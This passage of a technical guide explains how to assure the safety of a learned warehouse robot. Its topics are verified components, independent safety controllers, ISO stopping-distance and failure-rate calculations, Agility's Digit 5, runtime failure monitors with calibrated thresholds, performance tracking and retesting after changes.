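The model of the robot's motion is approximate too, and a small change to it can reverse the result. In one of the systems that Sasaki and colleagues describe, a network must bring a pendulum into a required range. Three tools proved that it does when it updates its command every 0.05 seconds. A fourth tool, which treats the network as responding continuously, found that it fails. Engineers can allow for uncertainty by including a range of errors in the model, like the 0.1 metres of wheel slip in the earlier example, and measuring whether the real errors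 stay within it. A wider range is easier to justify but makes the proof harder.

### What could be proved about the bin robot

These objections are strongest for a proof about the whole policy. Many safety rules concern distances, positions and speeds, which the robot can measure without interpreting an image. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026) therefore divides the policy in two. A large model interprets the images and instructions and passes a short list of numbers, each between −1 and 1, to a small network with two layers of 32 units. The small network also receives measurements such as laser distances, then chooses the movement.

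The verifier examines only the small network, but it covers every list of numbers that the large model could send, so the guarantee holds even if the large model mistakes a packer for a coat. The guarantee is probabilistic, so with a chosen level of confidence, at most a small share of the certified inputs are unsafe. The robot might encounter the unsafe ones more often than their share suggests. A separate program overrides unsafe actions when inputs fall outside the certified region. With that program in place, the robots had no safety violations in three simulated environments.

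Laser distances alone would not be enough in the packing bay. A rule against moving towards anything within half a metre would stop the robot from reaching a bin. The team could apply the rule only in the walkway, but then it would not protect a packer who reaches into the shelf. Proofs about small components could still support several other claims.

| Claim about the bin robot | What a proof could cover | What the team would still have to test |
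|---|---|---|
| The base never hits the shelf or conveyor | Every starting position and speed in a stated range, for a small driving controller | Whether braking, wheel slip and position errors stay within the assumed limits |
| The robot never commands the gripper to open over the walkway | Every measured arm position and every request from the policy, for a small release component | Whether the position measurements are accurate |
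| The arm stops within half a second | Every arm position, speeds up to 1 metre a second and loads up to 12 kg | Whether the motors and brakes perform as modelled |
| The arm never carries a bin above a person | Every reported position of a person, for a small route-checking component | Whether the sensors detect everyone |
| The robot drops fewer than 1 bin in 200 moves | Very little, because grip depends on friction, wear and how people pack the bins | The drop rate itself |

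The second requirement, fewer than one dangerous stop failure per million hours, needs more than a proof about the controller. The proof could rule out a mistake in the logic that decides when to stop, but a sensor could still fail or a brake could wear out.

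## Surrounding the learned controller with an independent safety system

Since nobody can yet verify a whole learned policy, engineers usually add a separate safety controller that can override its movement commands. The safety controller limits the arm's speed, force and position, and can stop the robot. Researchers call this arrangement runtime assurance, or a Simplex architecture. The policy can then make many mistakes without hurting anyone, and engineers have to justify a short program and some familiar hardware instead of millions of parameters.

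### From detecting a person to starting again

On the bin robot, the safety controller has its own sensors, such as laser scanners that measure the distance to the nearest object in each direction, and its own connection to the brakes. Sharing a camera with the policy would cost less, but one dirty lens could then disable both systems. The policy also cannot change the safety controller's settings.

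The safety controller checks its measurements against a few fixed rules many times a second. The most important rule, which standards call speed and separation monitoring, stops the arm when a person comes closer than a set distance. Another approach, power and force limiting, allows contact but keeps the force too low to injure. ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for robots that share space with people, sets a limit of 140 newtons for a hand trapped against a surface. The packing bay needs the distance rule because a full 12 kg bin weighs about 118 newtons, and that weight alone would use up most of that limit if the arm lowered the bin onto a packer's fingers.

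When the measurements show that a rule has been broken, the safety controller starts a fallback action, such as slowing or stopping the robot. A category 0 stop cuts the power immediately. A category 1 stop keeps the power on until the machine has braked to a halt, then cuts the power. A category 2 stop leaves the power on after the machine has halted. The bin robot could use a category 1 stop, with brakes held shut by springs and a gripper that stays closed without electricity.

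Restarting needs rules too, because a packer who is out of the scanner's view may be crouching behind the shelf. After someone has walked past, the robot might resume automatically once everyone has been at least 1.8 metres away for two seconds (these figures are illustrative). The extra 0.3 metres beyond the stopping threshold keeps the arm from repeatedly stopping and starting when somebody stands near the threshold. After a collision or an emergency stop, a person should check the bay, reset the system from a spot where the whole bay is visible, and then give a separate command to start.

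A learned policy complicates the restart. During the pause, a packer may have straightened the bin or taken something out of it, and the policy's training may not have included any half-finished moves. Testers should include rollouts that begin from an interrupted move, and the safety controller can cap the speed for the first few seconds after the restart.

### How far away the robot has to stop

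ISO/TS 15066 also gives a formula for the minimum distance, which ISO 10218-2, the standard for industrial robot installations, has included since 2025. With constant speeds, it is

S = v_h (T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + B + C + Z.

Here v_h is the person's speed towards the robot, v_r is the robot's speed towards the person, T_r is the time the sensors and safety controller take to react, and T_s is the time the robot then takes to stop. B is the braking distance. C allows for a part of the body reaching into the monitored area before the sensor detects it, and Z allows for errors in measuring where the person and the robot are.

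Suppose a packer walks at 1.6 metres a second towards the bin robot's arm, which is moving at 1.0 metre a second. The system reacts in 0.1 seconds, and the arm stops 0.3 seconds later after travelling another 0.15 metres. The allowances C and Z come to 0.30 metres together. (All these figures are illustrative.)

- The packer covers 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) = 0.64 metres.
- The arm covers 1.0 × 0.1 = 0.10 metres before it starts to brake.
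- Braking takes 0.15 metres.
- The allowances add 0.30 metres.

The minimum distance is therefore 1.19 metres, and the packer's walking accounts for more than half of it. The bin robot's second requirement, a stop within half a second when anyone comes within 1.5 metres, allows slightly more time. If the arm uses the whole half second, braking for 0.4 seconds over 0.20 metres, the minimum distance rises to 1.40 metres, which leaves 0.10 metres to spare.

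Small changes in the assumptions can remove that margin.

| Change to the 1.19-metre example | Minimum distance |
|---|---|
| The packer rushes at 2 metres a second | 1.35 m |
| The system reacts in 0.3 seconds instead of 0.1 | 1.71 m |
| Worn brakes double the stopping time and the braking distance | 1.82 m |
| The scanner detects only legs, so the allowances have to include 0.85 metres for an outstretched arm | At least 1.74 m |
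| The robot's arm moves at 0.5 metres a second, with equally strong braking | 0.79 m |

Each extra tenth of a second of reaction time adds 0.26 metres, because both the packer and the arm keep moving. Engineers should therefore measure the delay on the installed machine, including any image-processing time for cameras, and check the brakes at regular intervals.

The last row is relevant to the operator's wish for a stopping distance of 0.8 metres. That distance is far too short at full speed. It would satisfy the formula if the arm had already slowed to half speed before anyone came that close, but only by one centimetre, which leaves almost no margin. Some safety controllers do slow the robot in stages as a person approaches, recalculating the required distance using the current speed.

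### How often the stop function may fail

The distance is useful only if the stop works. ISO 13849-1, a standard for the safety-related parts of machine controls, grades safety functions by performance level.

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per million hours |
|---|---|
| a | 10 to 100 |
| b | 3 to 10 |
| c | 1 to 3 |
| d | 0.1 to 1 |
| e | 0.01 to 0.1 |

Analysts choose the level by considering how serious an injury could be, how often people are exposed to the danger and whether they could get out of the way. In the packing bay, the arm could injure someone seriously and people are often near it, but they can usually step back from something moving at 1 metre a second. These conditions require level d, which matches the limit of fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours.

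The calculation starts with every part that must work for the robot to stop. Suppose the scanner fails dangerously 0.9 times per million hours and the logic unit 0.6 times. The switch that cuts the motor power wears out with use, so its manufacturer states a B10D, the number of operations by which 10% of such switches have failed dangerously. Under the standard, the average life is ten times that number. If B10D is 200,000 and the switch operates once an hour, the average life is 2 million hours, or 0.5 failures per million hours. Since the stop fails if any of these parts fails, the rates add up to 2.0 per million hours, which is level c and twice the permitted rate.

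Engineers can improve the figure by installing two channels, each with its own scanner, logic unit and switch, and each able to stop the robot alone. The standard provides tables for such designs, but a simplified formula shows where the improvement comes from:

combined rate ≈ βλ + (1 − DC) λ² T.

λ is the dangerous failure rate of one channel. DC is the share of dangerous failures that automatic self-tests detect, after which the robot halts. T is the time between full inspections, and β is the share of failures that disable both channels at once, for instance through a voltage surge. If λ is 2 per million hours, DC is 90%, T is 4,000 hours and β is 5%, the first term is 0.1 failures per million hours and the second is 0.0016.

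The two channels together therefore fail about a tenth as often as the limit allows, and nearly all of these failures come from a single cause that disables both channels. A third identical channel would barely help, but replacing one scanner with a different type might. Two channels also make inspections more useful, because an inspector can find a fault in one while the other still works.

These calculations cover only parts that break at random. They don't account for a programming mistake in the stop logic, which is present in every copy from the first day. Engineers try to prevent such mistakes through strict development procedures and tests, and formal verification is practical for logic this short. ISO 13849-1 also sets requirements for the design and software, which must be met however low the failure rate is.

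### Digit 5 and the removal of barriers

Digit, a humanoid made by the American company Agility Robotics, does much the same work as the invented bin robot. Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* reports that by the third generation, Digit's only functional safety device was a remote emergency stop. The company then added a safety controller outside the robot, but when communication with it failed, Digit fell over, which created a new danger. The next version had an onboard safety controller, a category 1 stop and a handheld control that let staff intervene. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* reports that the onboard controller provides safety functions that meet performance level d.

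Agility still didn't consider this enough for Digit to work among people and kept every deployed robot behind barriers, which limited what customers could do with it. TMTPost's *Agility上市，人形机器人开始计算“转化率”*, a Chinese article from November 2026, recounts Amazon's test of two Digits in a warehouse near Seattle in 2023. When the companies discussed expanding the test, Amazon pointed out that certifying its own wheeled robot had taken three or four years, and questioned how a robot that has to balance could be certified.

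Agility designed Digit 5, which it unveiled in September 2026, to work near people without barriers. *Agility Launches Digit 5* (Koetsier, 2026) describes a safety system with three layers: AI software that detects people and triggers a stop or an evasive movement, lights and sounds that warn them, and an independent safety controller. Digit 5 can also sit down, and *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes it dropping to its knees when a person comes round a corner.

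The safety decisions are made on the robot, so they don't depend on a cloud connection, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots expand* (2026). Agility is also working with FORT Robotics, which makes safety equipment. *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* (Koetsier, 2026) mentions a pendant that lets a manager stop a robot immediately, and systems that extend detection beyond the robot's own sensors. The first customers should receive Digit 5 in the first half of 2027, with general availability planned for the end of that year.

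Nearly all of this comes from Agility, which is more confident in some statements than in others. In McKinsey's *Meet your robotic coworker*, the company says of working safely near people, "It's a hard problem to solve, but we have solved it." On 11 November 2026, MoveTheNeedle.news still called this capability a development objective for Digit 5. Agility had not announced an independent certificate for it by then.

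Agility Robotics' *Beyond the Hype* reports that an earlier version of its Digit robot passed a field evaluation at a customer's warehouse by a laboratory that the US workplace safety regulator recognises. Such evaluations check for mechanical, electric-shock and interaction hazards on site. Agility concludes that the result "proves that Digit is ready for real-world applications", but acknowledges on the same page that the evaluations are site-specific. The result is therefore weak evidence about another warehouse, and weaker still about a redesigned robot without barriers.

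Certificates for components and suppliers are also easy to misread. FORT Robotics' *FORT Wireless E-Stop Pro* advertises a wearable stop button whose commands are certified to SIL 3, a grade on a related scale that roughly corresponds to performance level e. The certification covers sending the command, not whether a robot that receives it will stop without falling. NVIDIA, which supplies the computer for Digit 5's person detection, has an inspection laboratory that six certification bodies recognise as part of their process, but that recognition does not certify Digit 5.

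Other companies have obtained certificates for complete robots. China Money Network's *TÜV Rheinland Certifies Multiple Robot Products at IFA 2026* (2026) reports that the testing company TÜV Rheinland issued electrical, mechanical and functional safety certificates for AGIBOT's A3 Ultra robot. A buyer would need to check which safety functions such a certificate covers, at what performance level, and whether it covers use near people without a barrier.

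### When stopping causes harm

Legged robots pose a larger risk near people than wheeled ones, as Claims Journal points out. Digit 5 weighs 129 kg and stands about 1.81 metres tall. If it lost power while standing and fell without bending, its head would land about 1.8 metres from its feet, well beyond the 1.19 metres calculated for the wheeled robot. Cutting the power, the obvious way to make most machines safe, could therefore injure someone the robot would otherwise have missed.

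The category 1 stop is the usual remedy. heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* explains that the motors keep their power until the robot can stop without falling over. Sitting also brings the robot's body closer to the ground, so it has less far to fall if something else fails. But both actions take time and depend on working motors. If sitting took one second after the 0.1-second reaction, for example, a person walking at 1.6 metres a second would cover 1.76 metres before the robot was seated.

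Digit 5 may also rely on learned software to keep its balance as it sits down. According to NVIDIA, Agility trains Digit's whole-body controller by reinforcement learning in millions of parallel simulated episodes. If Digit 5 uses such a controller to sit, its fallback relies on the kind of component that the safety system is supposed to guard against. Agility could respond by making the sitting movement simple, testing it thousands of times with different loads and floors, and designing the legs to fold downwards when the power fails. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025), a review of 121 studies, lists control methods that tolerate hardware failures and falls among recent research trends. A wheeled robot avoids much of the problem where the floor is flat and the job doesn't need legs, as in the packing bay.

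A wheeled robot can still stop in a bad position. The bin robot's designers would have to consider cases such as these.

| Situation | Problem with simply freezing | Possible fallback |
|---|---|---|
| The arm is holding a full bin over the walkway | Somebody may walk under it | Stop with the gripper closed, sound a warning, and lower the bin once nobody is near |
| The bin is pressing a packer's hand against the shelf | The hand stays trapped | Stop, then let people push the arm back by hand |
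| The bin is half on the moving belt | The belt pulls it out of the gripper | Stop the conveyor as well |
| The base is in front of a fire exit | People can't get out | Provide a brake release so that staff can roll the robot away |

Each special case complicates the safety controller, which was trusted because it was simple. The designers should keep these cases few and choose between fallbacks using measurements the safety controller already has, such as the arm's position. They should remove other cases by changing the layout, for instance by keeping the robot's route away from the fire exit. Frequent needless stops are also a safety problem because they give staff a reason to cover the scanner or switch it off.

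### When the sensors miss someone

A laser scanner can treat every unexpected object as a person, so it does not need to recognise people. This works well in an empty walkway, where the worst result is an unnecessary stop for an object such as a bucket. The same rule would prevent any work near the shelf, where the arm has to approach bins all day. Developers therefore want software that can distinguish a person from a bin, and that software is usually learned.

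An independent safety controller that relies on a learned detector to report people does not protect anyone the detector misses. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that someone approaches the arm once an hour, and that the detector misses one approach in 10,000. The stop function then fails 100 times per million hours, which is 100 times the limit, even though the hardware calculation gave only 0.1 failures per million hours. The performance level of the electronics therefore does not apply to the whole stop function.

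The team can reduce its reliance on the detector. In the walkway, it can keep the rule that any object triggers a stop. At the shelf, it can limit the arm to a slow speed and a low force, so that if the detector misses a hand, the arm bumps it instead of breaking a finger. The team can also add a different type of sensor to check the same area. If that sensor missed one approach in 100, independently of the detector, both would miss only one in a million. But a packer crouching behind a stack of bins might be invisible to both, so the testers have to measure how often the two fail together instead of multiplying their miss rates.

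Agility Robotics accepts that learned detection needs its own evidence. The company wants developers to measure how well the models perform, determine why they fail, detect failures as they happen, and keep monitoring deployed models for unfamiliar conditions and declining performance. These aims are sensible but are not yet results. The rules for approving learned safety functions are a separate matter, covered by the regulations and standards.

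Even a perfect detector will miss a person hidden behind a rack. If the person steps out 0.8 metres from the arm, the gap is already smaller than the robot needs. Sensors mounted in the building could detect the person earlier, and NVIDIA has released an open-source design for such a system in early access. Slowing the robot near blind corners or moving the rack would be cheaper.

A stop pendant is useful for faults that a supervisor notices, but it can't replace detection. If the supervisor takes one second to notice the danger and press the button, the bin robot's arm travels a metre before the system begins to react.

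### When the robot keeps its distance but does the wrong thing

A distance rule does not stop a robot from doing its job badly. The bin robot could set a bin on the packing-desk computer, crush one against the shelf or deliver one with a leaking battery inside, all without coming near a person.

The team can extend the safety controller to some of these cases. The controller could keep the gripper closed over the walkway, cap the gripping force, refuse bins that weigh more than 12 kg and forbid the arm from entering the space above the desk. Each rule depends on a position, force or weight that ordinary sensors can measure. Such measurements would not reveal the leaking battery or show that the policy has picked the wrong bin. For those two problems, the team has to rely on tests of the policy, procedures for the people who pack the bins, and a runtime monitor that warns of task failures.

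The safety controller can also affect how well the robot does its task. Stopping the arm from 1 metre a second in 0.3 seconds puts a sideways force of about 40 newtons on the grip of a 12 kg bin, in addition to the bin's weight. A bin that stays in the gripper during normal moves might slip during a sudden stop. The 598 moves that test the drop requirement should therefore take place with the safety controller switched on and people walking through the bay.

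## Detecting failure and unfamiliar conditions during operation

The bin robot's test results describe the machine as it was during the tests. By winter, its gripper pads have worn, the camera has shifted on its bracket, and the packers have found a quicker way to stack the shelf. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (Ward, Ho and colleagues, 2026) lists hardware wear, sensor drift, changing surroundings and operators' behaviour as reasons why error rates measured beforehand may no longer hold. Even without such changes, a robot that passed the 598-move test could drop almost four bins a day.

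The safety controller won't prevent most of these drops, so engineers add runtime monitors. A monitor repeatedly calculates a score while the robot works and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Monitors miss far too many failures to replace the safety controller.

### What runtime monitors measure

Some monitors check whether the robot's input is unfamiliar. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, do this with two neural networks. One network, g, has random parameters that never change. Engineers train the other, f, to reproduce g's outputs on observations O from successful rollouts. The score is

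s(O) = ‖f(O) − g(O)‖.

The networks nearly agree on familiar observations, so the score is low, but it rises on unfamiliar ones because f wasn't trained on anything similar. However, *EqC* (2026) points out that a policy may cope well with a new scene and fail in a familiar one because of a slip, a hidden object or accumulated small errors. In the packing bay, such a monitor might flag every orange bin, although the robot moves them well, and miss a worn gripper pad that looks like a new one.

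Other monitors check whether the policy's predicted actions are consistent. Many policies generate movements partly at random, so a monitor can request several plans for the same moment and compare them. Good plans can still differ widely, since passing an obstacle on the left may be as good as passing it on the right. Römer and colleagues therefore measure entropy, which stays fairly low when the plans fall into a few clear groups. Another method, STAC, compares the overlapping parts of consecutive plans. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) found in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* that STAC took 1.45 seconds per step because it generates 256 plans each time, while their own score took about 0.04 seconds.

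A policy can also fail while its actions remain consistent. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) reports that action consistency works well for detecting failures in which the robot makes rapid, jerky movements. Measuring how unusual the policy's internal state is tends to work better when the robot retries the same action endlessly or makes a default movement unrelated to the scene.

Developers can also train a detector on those internal states. *SAFE* (2025) describes a small network that learns from successful and failed rollouts to turn the policy's internal state into a failure score. The internal states of failing rollouts looked similar across tasks, which suggested that one detector could serve many tasks. On simulated tasks left out of its training, the detector scored a random failure higher than a random success about 78% of the time. This approach needs examples of failure, and at four drops a day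 the bin robot would take more than a week to produce 30. A new version of the policy may also need a new detector.

A score alone doesn't explain what went wrong. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) split the policy's internal activity into features and name many of them, such as "gripper near the bowl". Their monitor can then report, for instance, that the policy chose to close the gripper before detecting that the bowl was within reach. The explanations are still unreliable. For one policy, the monitor named the right type of failure in only 15 of 48 simulated cases.

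Vision-language models can judge from images and the written instruction whether the robot has done what it was asked to do, so they might notice that it has delivered the wrong bin. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 such models on recordings of 2,197 finished attempts. The best had a balanced accuracy of 77% (the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures), compared with 50% for guessing. The models did well when an object visibly moved, but none exceeded 60% on assembly tasks that depend on contact. They also tended to answer "success" when the evidence was unclear.

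Special training does not reliably make an AI model better at telling a robot's successes from its failures. In *RoboJev*, Chen (2026) trained a model that ranked a success above a failure 99.3% of the time on the type of robot used in its training. On other laboratories' robots, it did so 89.0% of the time, slightly less than the 90.0% it achieved before the extra training.

These methods miss different failures, so it makes sense to combine them. Agia found that using fast checks of action consistency with slower checks of task progress led to earlier and more reliable intervention than any single monitor.

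### Choosing a threshold by conformal calibration

A score needs a threshold, and conformal calibration sets one from successful rollouts alone. In its simplest form, the team would:

1. Record *n* successful moves within the operating context, none of which it used to train the monitor.
2. Note the highest score in each move.
3. Choose α, the largest acceptable share of successful moves that trigger an alarm.
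4. Sort the *n* scores and use the *k*-th smallest as the threshold, where k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

With 99 moves and an α of 5%, the threshold is the 95th smallest score. If the next successful move comes from the same conditions, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. Only five of those places are above the threshold, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%.

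A small calibration set can't guarantee a low false-alarm rate. Römer and colleagues had only ten successful rollouts for each of their physical tasks. With the highest of ten scores as the threshold, this simple method guarantees only that the rate is at most 1 in 11, or about 9%. A 1% limit for the bin robot would need at least 99 successful moves, or about two hours of work. As in the drop test, the team should spread those moves over several shifts.

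Scores usually vary during a task, so a single threshold may be too high for the parts where scores are normally low. Xu and colleagues calculate a threshold μ_t + h_t for each moment *t*, where μ_t is the average score of successful rollouts at that moment and h_t is a margin. They choose the margins so that at least a share 1 − α of successful rollouts stay below the threshold throughout.

The guarantee does not cover missed failures. Even a monitor that produced random numbers could satisfy it, so testers still have to measure how many real failures a monitor catches.

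### How distribution shift breaks the guarantee

The guarantee holds only while new moves resemble the calibration moves, so it lapses in the unfamiliar conditions that the monitor is supposed to detect. Suppose sunlight through a new skylight raises the score of every move. A monitor calibrated for 5% false alarms might then flag 60% of successful moves, or almost 480 a day. (These figures are illustrative.)

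Xu and colleagues saw this on a physical robot. They calibrated thresholds in familiar conditions, then tested the robot in new ones. In one task, it had to fold a crumpled towel with an unfamiliar spatula beside it. In another, it had to wipe up a spill with a green towel after training only with white and grey ones. Most scoring methods performed worse, and some flagged nearly every successful rollout, though many of those rollouts were slow or jerky, which makes the flags more understandable. Thresholds calibrated in the new conditions worked better, but calibrating them required successful rollouts from those conditions, which are not available when a robot first encounters an unfamiliar situation.

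Developers can prepare a failure monitor for some changes by including them in its training and calibration data. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) added clutter, new objects and reworded instructions to the rollouts used for both. It measured the results with the F1 score, which is high only if a monitor catches most failures and most of its alarms are correct. For one policy on a physical robot, the extra variety raised F1 from 0.41 to 0.54. But more than half of the rollouts failed, so always predicting failure would have scored 0.73. For a second policy, F1 rose from 0.75 to 0.81, just above the 0.77 for always predicting failure. Rajaprakash and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't restore the formal guarantee.

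### What experiments have found

In Xu and colleagues' tests, the best score for each task averaged about 76% balanced accuracy in simulation and 74% on physical robots. Römer and colleagues reduced false alarms by flagging trouble only when an input was unfamiliar and disagreement among planned actions was high. The table shows their results and those of Ahmed and colleagues.

| Monitor and tasks | Failures caught | Successful rollouts flagged | Typical time of alarm |
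|---|---|---|---|
| Römer and colleagues, three simulated and two physical tasks, sensitive threshold | 91% | 35% | 30% of the way to the time limit |
| The same tasks, threshold with a conformal guarantee | 72% | 16% | 47% of the way to the time limit |
| Ahmed and colleagues, four simulated tasks | 99% | 3% | 10 steps after the failure began |
| Ahmed and colleagues, placing a pot and its lid on a physical stove | 8 of 11 | 1 of 8 | 2 seconds before the operator stopped the arm |

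Ahmed and colleagues report impressive results in simulation, but their stove result comes from the best version of their monitor, and the main version did not clearly beat chance on the physical robot. In another physical task, stacking cups, the best version caught every attempt that failed on the second cup and none that failed on the first. Ward and colleagues' monitor caught 95% of failures and passed 88% of normal runs in a data-centre cabling task, but their sample was also small, at 16 test runs, and a person was steering the robot.

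Some of the apparent success of failure detection may come from how researchers end rollouts. A successful rollout usually stops when the robot finishes, while a failed one runs until the time limit, so a monitor can look accurate just by flagging rollouts that run long. In *EgoOddball*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) replaced the monitor of Römer and colleagues with a clock that used no sensors. The clock matched or exceeded the monitor's balanced accuracy on four of five tasks, including pushing a T-shaped block, where it reached 97% against the monitor's 71%. In a separate simulated experiment, changing only the rule for ending rollouts raised a clock's balanced accuracy from 50% to 96.5%.

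The clock did not significantly beat the monitor on a measure that penalises late alarms. Ahmed and colleagues also found that their monitor raised the alarm 10 to 28 steps after a failure began, while a time limit took 49 to 158 steps. Still, Li and colleagues conclude that nobody has yet demonstrated useful early warning. In their largest test, adding camera images to the robot's own positions and movements improved the ranking of failures by only about a third of a percentage point. The packing bay's team could reasonably begin with a timer and the gripper's force readings, then check how much a more complex monitor adds.

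An alarm also has to leave time to respond. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) counts a detection as early only if the alarm comes no later than the failure. In its physical tests, failures in which the robot displaced an object happened after about 5 seconds on average, and failed placements or insertions after about 8. An operator across the bay could hardly react in that time, so the robot would have to respond by itself, for instance by pausing with the gripper closed.

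### Why most alarms are false

Suppose the bin robot fails in 0.5% of its 800 daily moves, and its monitor catches 90% of the failures and wrongly flags 5% of the successes. (The figures in this example are illustrative.) On an average day, the monitor catches 3.6 of the 4 failures and flags about 40 of the 796 successful moves. Only about one alarm in 12 is therefore real, although the monitor classifies roughly 95% of all moves correctly. The sensitive threshold of Römer and colleagues, with its 35% false-alarm rate, would produce about 279 false alarms a day in this bay.

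With 40 false alarms a day, someone has to check the robot about every 22 minutes, and will nearly always find nothing wrong. Packers will probably start clearing alarms without looking, and may then ignore the real ones too. For half of the alarms to be real, the monitor would have to flag only about 0.45% of successful moves while still catching 90% of failures.

The right threshold depends on the consequences of false alarms and missed failures. Suppose a false alarm wastes one minute, and a correct alarm saves 12 minutes of clearing up. The team could choose a higher threshold that catches only 60% of failures but flags just 1% of successes.

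| Threshold | True alarms a day | False alarms a day | Net saving if a drop costs 12 minutes | Net saving if a drop costs 2 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 3.6 | 40 | 3 minutes | 392 minutes |
| High | 2.4 | 8 | 21 minutes | 280 minutes |

The less sensitive monitor is better for ordinary bins, but the extra false alarms are worth accepting when the contents are costly. The table assumes that every true alarm comes in time to prevent the drop. If only half of them do, the low threshold loses 18 minutes a day with ordinary bins.

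*RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) tested whether acting on alarms is worthwhile by returning a simulation to the same moment and comparing responses. When the response was to stop and reset the robot, even an ideal detector could flag only 2.0% to 3.3% of successes before the harm from needless resets outweighed the benefit of catching failures. The limit could be lower in the packing bay, where failures are rare, unless a drop is much worse than a reset.

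False alarms are more tolerable if the robot responds with something less disruptive than stopping work, such as slowing down, taking another picture or asking a remote operator to look. *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning Via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (2026) describes a monitor that passes each anomaly to a vision-language model, which discards those it judges harmless. If this second check removed 80% of the packing bay's false alarms and 10% of its true ones, about 8 false and 3 true alarms a day would remain. But the results of Navasardyan and colleagues suggest that such a model might dismiss a slipping grip as harmless, so the team should let the gripper's force readings trigger an alarm without that check.

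### Tracking performance over weeks

Alarms about single moves won't reveal a slow decline. The team can detect one with a control chart, which plots regular counts against a limit they seldom exceed by chance. Ward and colleagues consider such classical methods poorly suited to robots' complex, time-dependent data, but daily totals are much simpler than that data.

Suppose the bin robot averages 2 drops a day in its first weeks. A common rule sets the upper limit for daily drops at the average plus three times its square root, which is 6.2 here, so 7 or more drops in one day would prompt an investigation. If the drops are independent, a false alarm occurs about once in 220 working days. If the average doubled to 4, it would take about nine working days, on average, for a day's drops to exceed the limit.

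A running total reacts faster to a modest, lasting change. Each day the team updates the total S from the day's drops *x*:

S ← max(0, S + x − 3).

Days with fewer than 3 drops reduce the total, and days with more increase it. If the team investigates when S reaches 6, the chart gives a false signal about once every 410 working days and detects a doubling in about six working days.

The team should also chart how often people help the robot. If packers start straightening bins before the arm reaches them, the number of drops may stay low while the robot gets worse.

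Near misses can give an earlier warning than failures because they are more common. Suppose the gripper's sensors record 100 slips and 10 drops a week, where a slip means the bin moves but does not fall. If both rise by half, the 15 drops will probably stay below the drop chart's weekly limit of about 19, while the 150 slips will exceed their limit of 130. Slips are useful as a warning of drops only if both have the same causes. The team also has to define a near miss by measurement, because a count based on people's reports can rise just because people report more carefully.

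The team should also chart the monitor's own alarms. If the monitor normally flags 40 successful moves a day, more than 58 would suggest that conditions have changed. The team should look for the cause before recalibrating, because repeatedly recalibrating on recent moves will gradually stop the monitor from flagging problems such as a worn gripper.

Rules for pausing the robot should be in place before it starts work, because a manager with a late delivery may find reasons to keep it running. Example rules for the packing bay follow.

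| Observation | Response |
|---|---|
| The arm fails to stop in time, or carries a bin above a person | Pause at once |
| The running total of drops reaches 6 | Pause before the next shift and inspect the gripper, camera and recent videos |
| More than 130 slips in a week | Inspect the gripper pads before the next shift |
| The monitor flags more than 58 successful moves in a day | Compare the bay with the written operating context, and pause if anything lies outside it |
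| Packers help the robot more than 20 times in a day | Ask them why, and test the moves they describe |

Whoever has the authority to stop the robot should be able to apply these rules without permission from production staff. Each rule needs a condition for restarting, such as finding the cause, fixing it and passing the relevant tests again. If the team can't find the cause, it can keep looking while restricting the robot to moves the problem hasn't affected, such as those from the bottom row.

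## Reusing evidence for another machine, another site or a new software version

After replacing a worn gripper or retraining the policy, the team has to decide which tests to repeat. Repeating every test after each change would keep the robot in testing for much of its life, but if the team skipped them all, it would be relying on results from before the change. A manufacturer faces the same choice when it installs a second robot in another packing bay.

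### What each piece of evidence depends on

The team can sort its evidence by asking what has to stay the same for each result to hold. The failure-rate calculation for the stop function depends mostly on the hardware design, so it applies to every copy built and maintained as specified. Measured stopping times and position errors apply only to the machine they were measured on, because two robots of the same model can have slightly different camera angles, brakes and joints. The drop rate depends on the policy version, the machine, the bins, the shelf and the light. Evidence that the robot stops for people also depends on the layout, which determines where someone can be hidden, and on who works there, because packers who have worked beside the arm for a year probably approach it differently from temporary staff.

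Even mounting the same hardware differently can affect its performance. Abuelsamen describes an experiment in which a robot hand rotated objects best with its palm facing up or down, and worst with its thumb pointing up or down.

| Change to the bin robot | Evidence the team can usually keep | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New gripper model | Reliability of the scanners and stop electronics | Hazard analysis of gripping and releasing; grip during a sudden stop and a power cut; stopping time if the weight differs; the full drop test |
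| Lamp moved | Stopping times, laser scanner tests | Light levels at the shelf; any camera-based detection of people; a short set of moves under the new light, then the full drop test if they go worse |
| New bin type | Stopping times, if the bin is no heavier | Hazard analysis of the new shape; grip tests; a drop test reported separately for the new type |
| Retrained policy | Hardware calculations; proofs about components that have not changed | The full drop test; moves that used to work; staged approaches at the shelf; calibration of the runtime monitor |
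| Second site, same model and policy | Hardware calculations; proofs, if their assumptions still hold | The operating context and hazard analysis; stopping times on the new machine; sensor coverage; a site acceptance test |

People are poor at guessing which changes matter. In the grasping experiments by Majumdar and colleagues, for example, a slightly different table height mattered far more than a person standing close by. A short test is therefore worthwhile after every change, even one that seems trivial.

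*A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*, from Toyota Research Institute, compares broadly trained models with single-task policies. Without further training, the broadly trained models did worse both in familiar physical conditions and on a robot station missing from the task's training data. With unfamiliar objects, there was no clear difference between the two. In simulation, models with further training clearly beat the single-task policies on 3 of 16 tasks in familiar conditions and on 10 of 16 when the conditions changed. Which policy performs better can therefore depend on the test conditions.

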